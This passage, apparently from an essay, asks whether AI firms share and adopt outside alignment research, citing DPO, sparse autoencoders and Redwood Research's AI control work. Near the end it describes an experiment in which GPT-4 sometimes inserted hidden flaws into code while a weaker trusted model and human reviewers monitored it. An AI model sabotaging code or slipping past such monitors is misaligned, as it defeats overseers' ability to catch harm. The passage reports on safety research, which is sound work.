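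Sharing infrastructure is riskier because the same computers and software can serve almost any purpose. Evaluations can reveal how to get the best performance out of a model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step," a trick that AI Dungeon players found. Researchers use it in testing, and developers can use it to improve their products. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons might also require partners to share knowledge that they want to keep from each other.

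Bucknall and colleagues give no risk rating higher than moderate, but the four areas they rate don't include methods for aligning a model. They mention RLHF as a safety technique that also improves performance, but don't assess whether rivals could safely share such techniques. They also judge the risks of cooperation without weighing them against its specific benefits in each area. Their ratings therefore support sharing ways to check and regulate AI more than sharing ways to align it. Private cooperation between American companies has likewise involved warnings and tests rather than training methods.

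### Whether outside ideas reach the companies

The case for publishing alignment ideas depends on developers using them. In *Anthropic*, a set of critical notes on the company's 2023 essay, Matuschak asks whether other companies would take any notice of the safety work Anthropic published, and why they would.

AI companies do pay attention when a method saves them money. In May 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published *Direct Preference Optimization*, which introduced a simpler way to train a model on people's choices between answers. Instead of using a reward model and reinforcement learning, as ordinary RLHF does, the method directly adjusts the language model to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The French company Mistral used it for a model released that December, and Meta used it for Llama 3 in 2024. University researchers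 changed how large companies trained their models without having to persuade them to accept a slower or weaker product.

Sparse autoencoders also spread quickly, although nobody could sell them directly. Researchers at Conjecture, including Lee Sharkey and Beren Millidge, publicly described using them to separate the concepts in a small model in December 2022, despite the company's strict secrecy rules. In autumn 2023, a team at Anthropic and a group of mostly independent researchers, including Sharkey, each published results on language models. Amodei says Anthropic made the discovery in parallel with others and that the technique already existed in signal processing. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were using sparse autoencoders on their own models by 2024. Anthropic used them to find over 30 million features in one version of Claude.

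If Conjecture had kept the idea secret, it would probably have delayed the field by months rather than years, because several groups were close to the same idea. DeepMind's later disappointment with the idea shows that companies can adopt an alignment idea without getting much safety from it.

AI control is a harder test because it requires developers to provide extra computation and skilled reviewers. In December 2023, Greenblatt and colleagues at the nonprofit Redwood Research published a way to get useful work from a model that might be trying to cause harm. In their experiments, GPT-4 wrote programs and sometimes tried to insert hidden flaws. GPT-3.5, a weaker but trusted model, rated how suspicious each program looked, and people had time to check only a few of the most suspicious. The method makes a powerful model safer to use without making it more capable, so the spillover should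 be small.

DeepMind's 2025 paper on AGI safety draws on this work and makes monitoring a second line of defence in case a model turns out to be misaligned. One of the largest developers thus adopted the idea about 16 months after an outside group published it. But the paper is a research plan, so it can't show how much delay or expense DeepMind would accept to carry it out while competitors were catching up.
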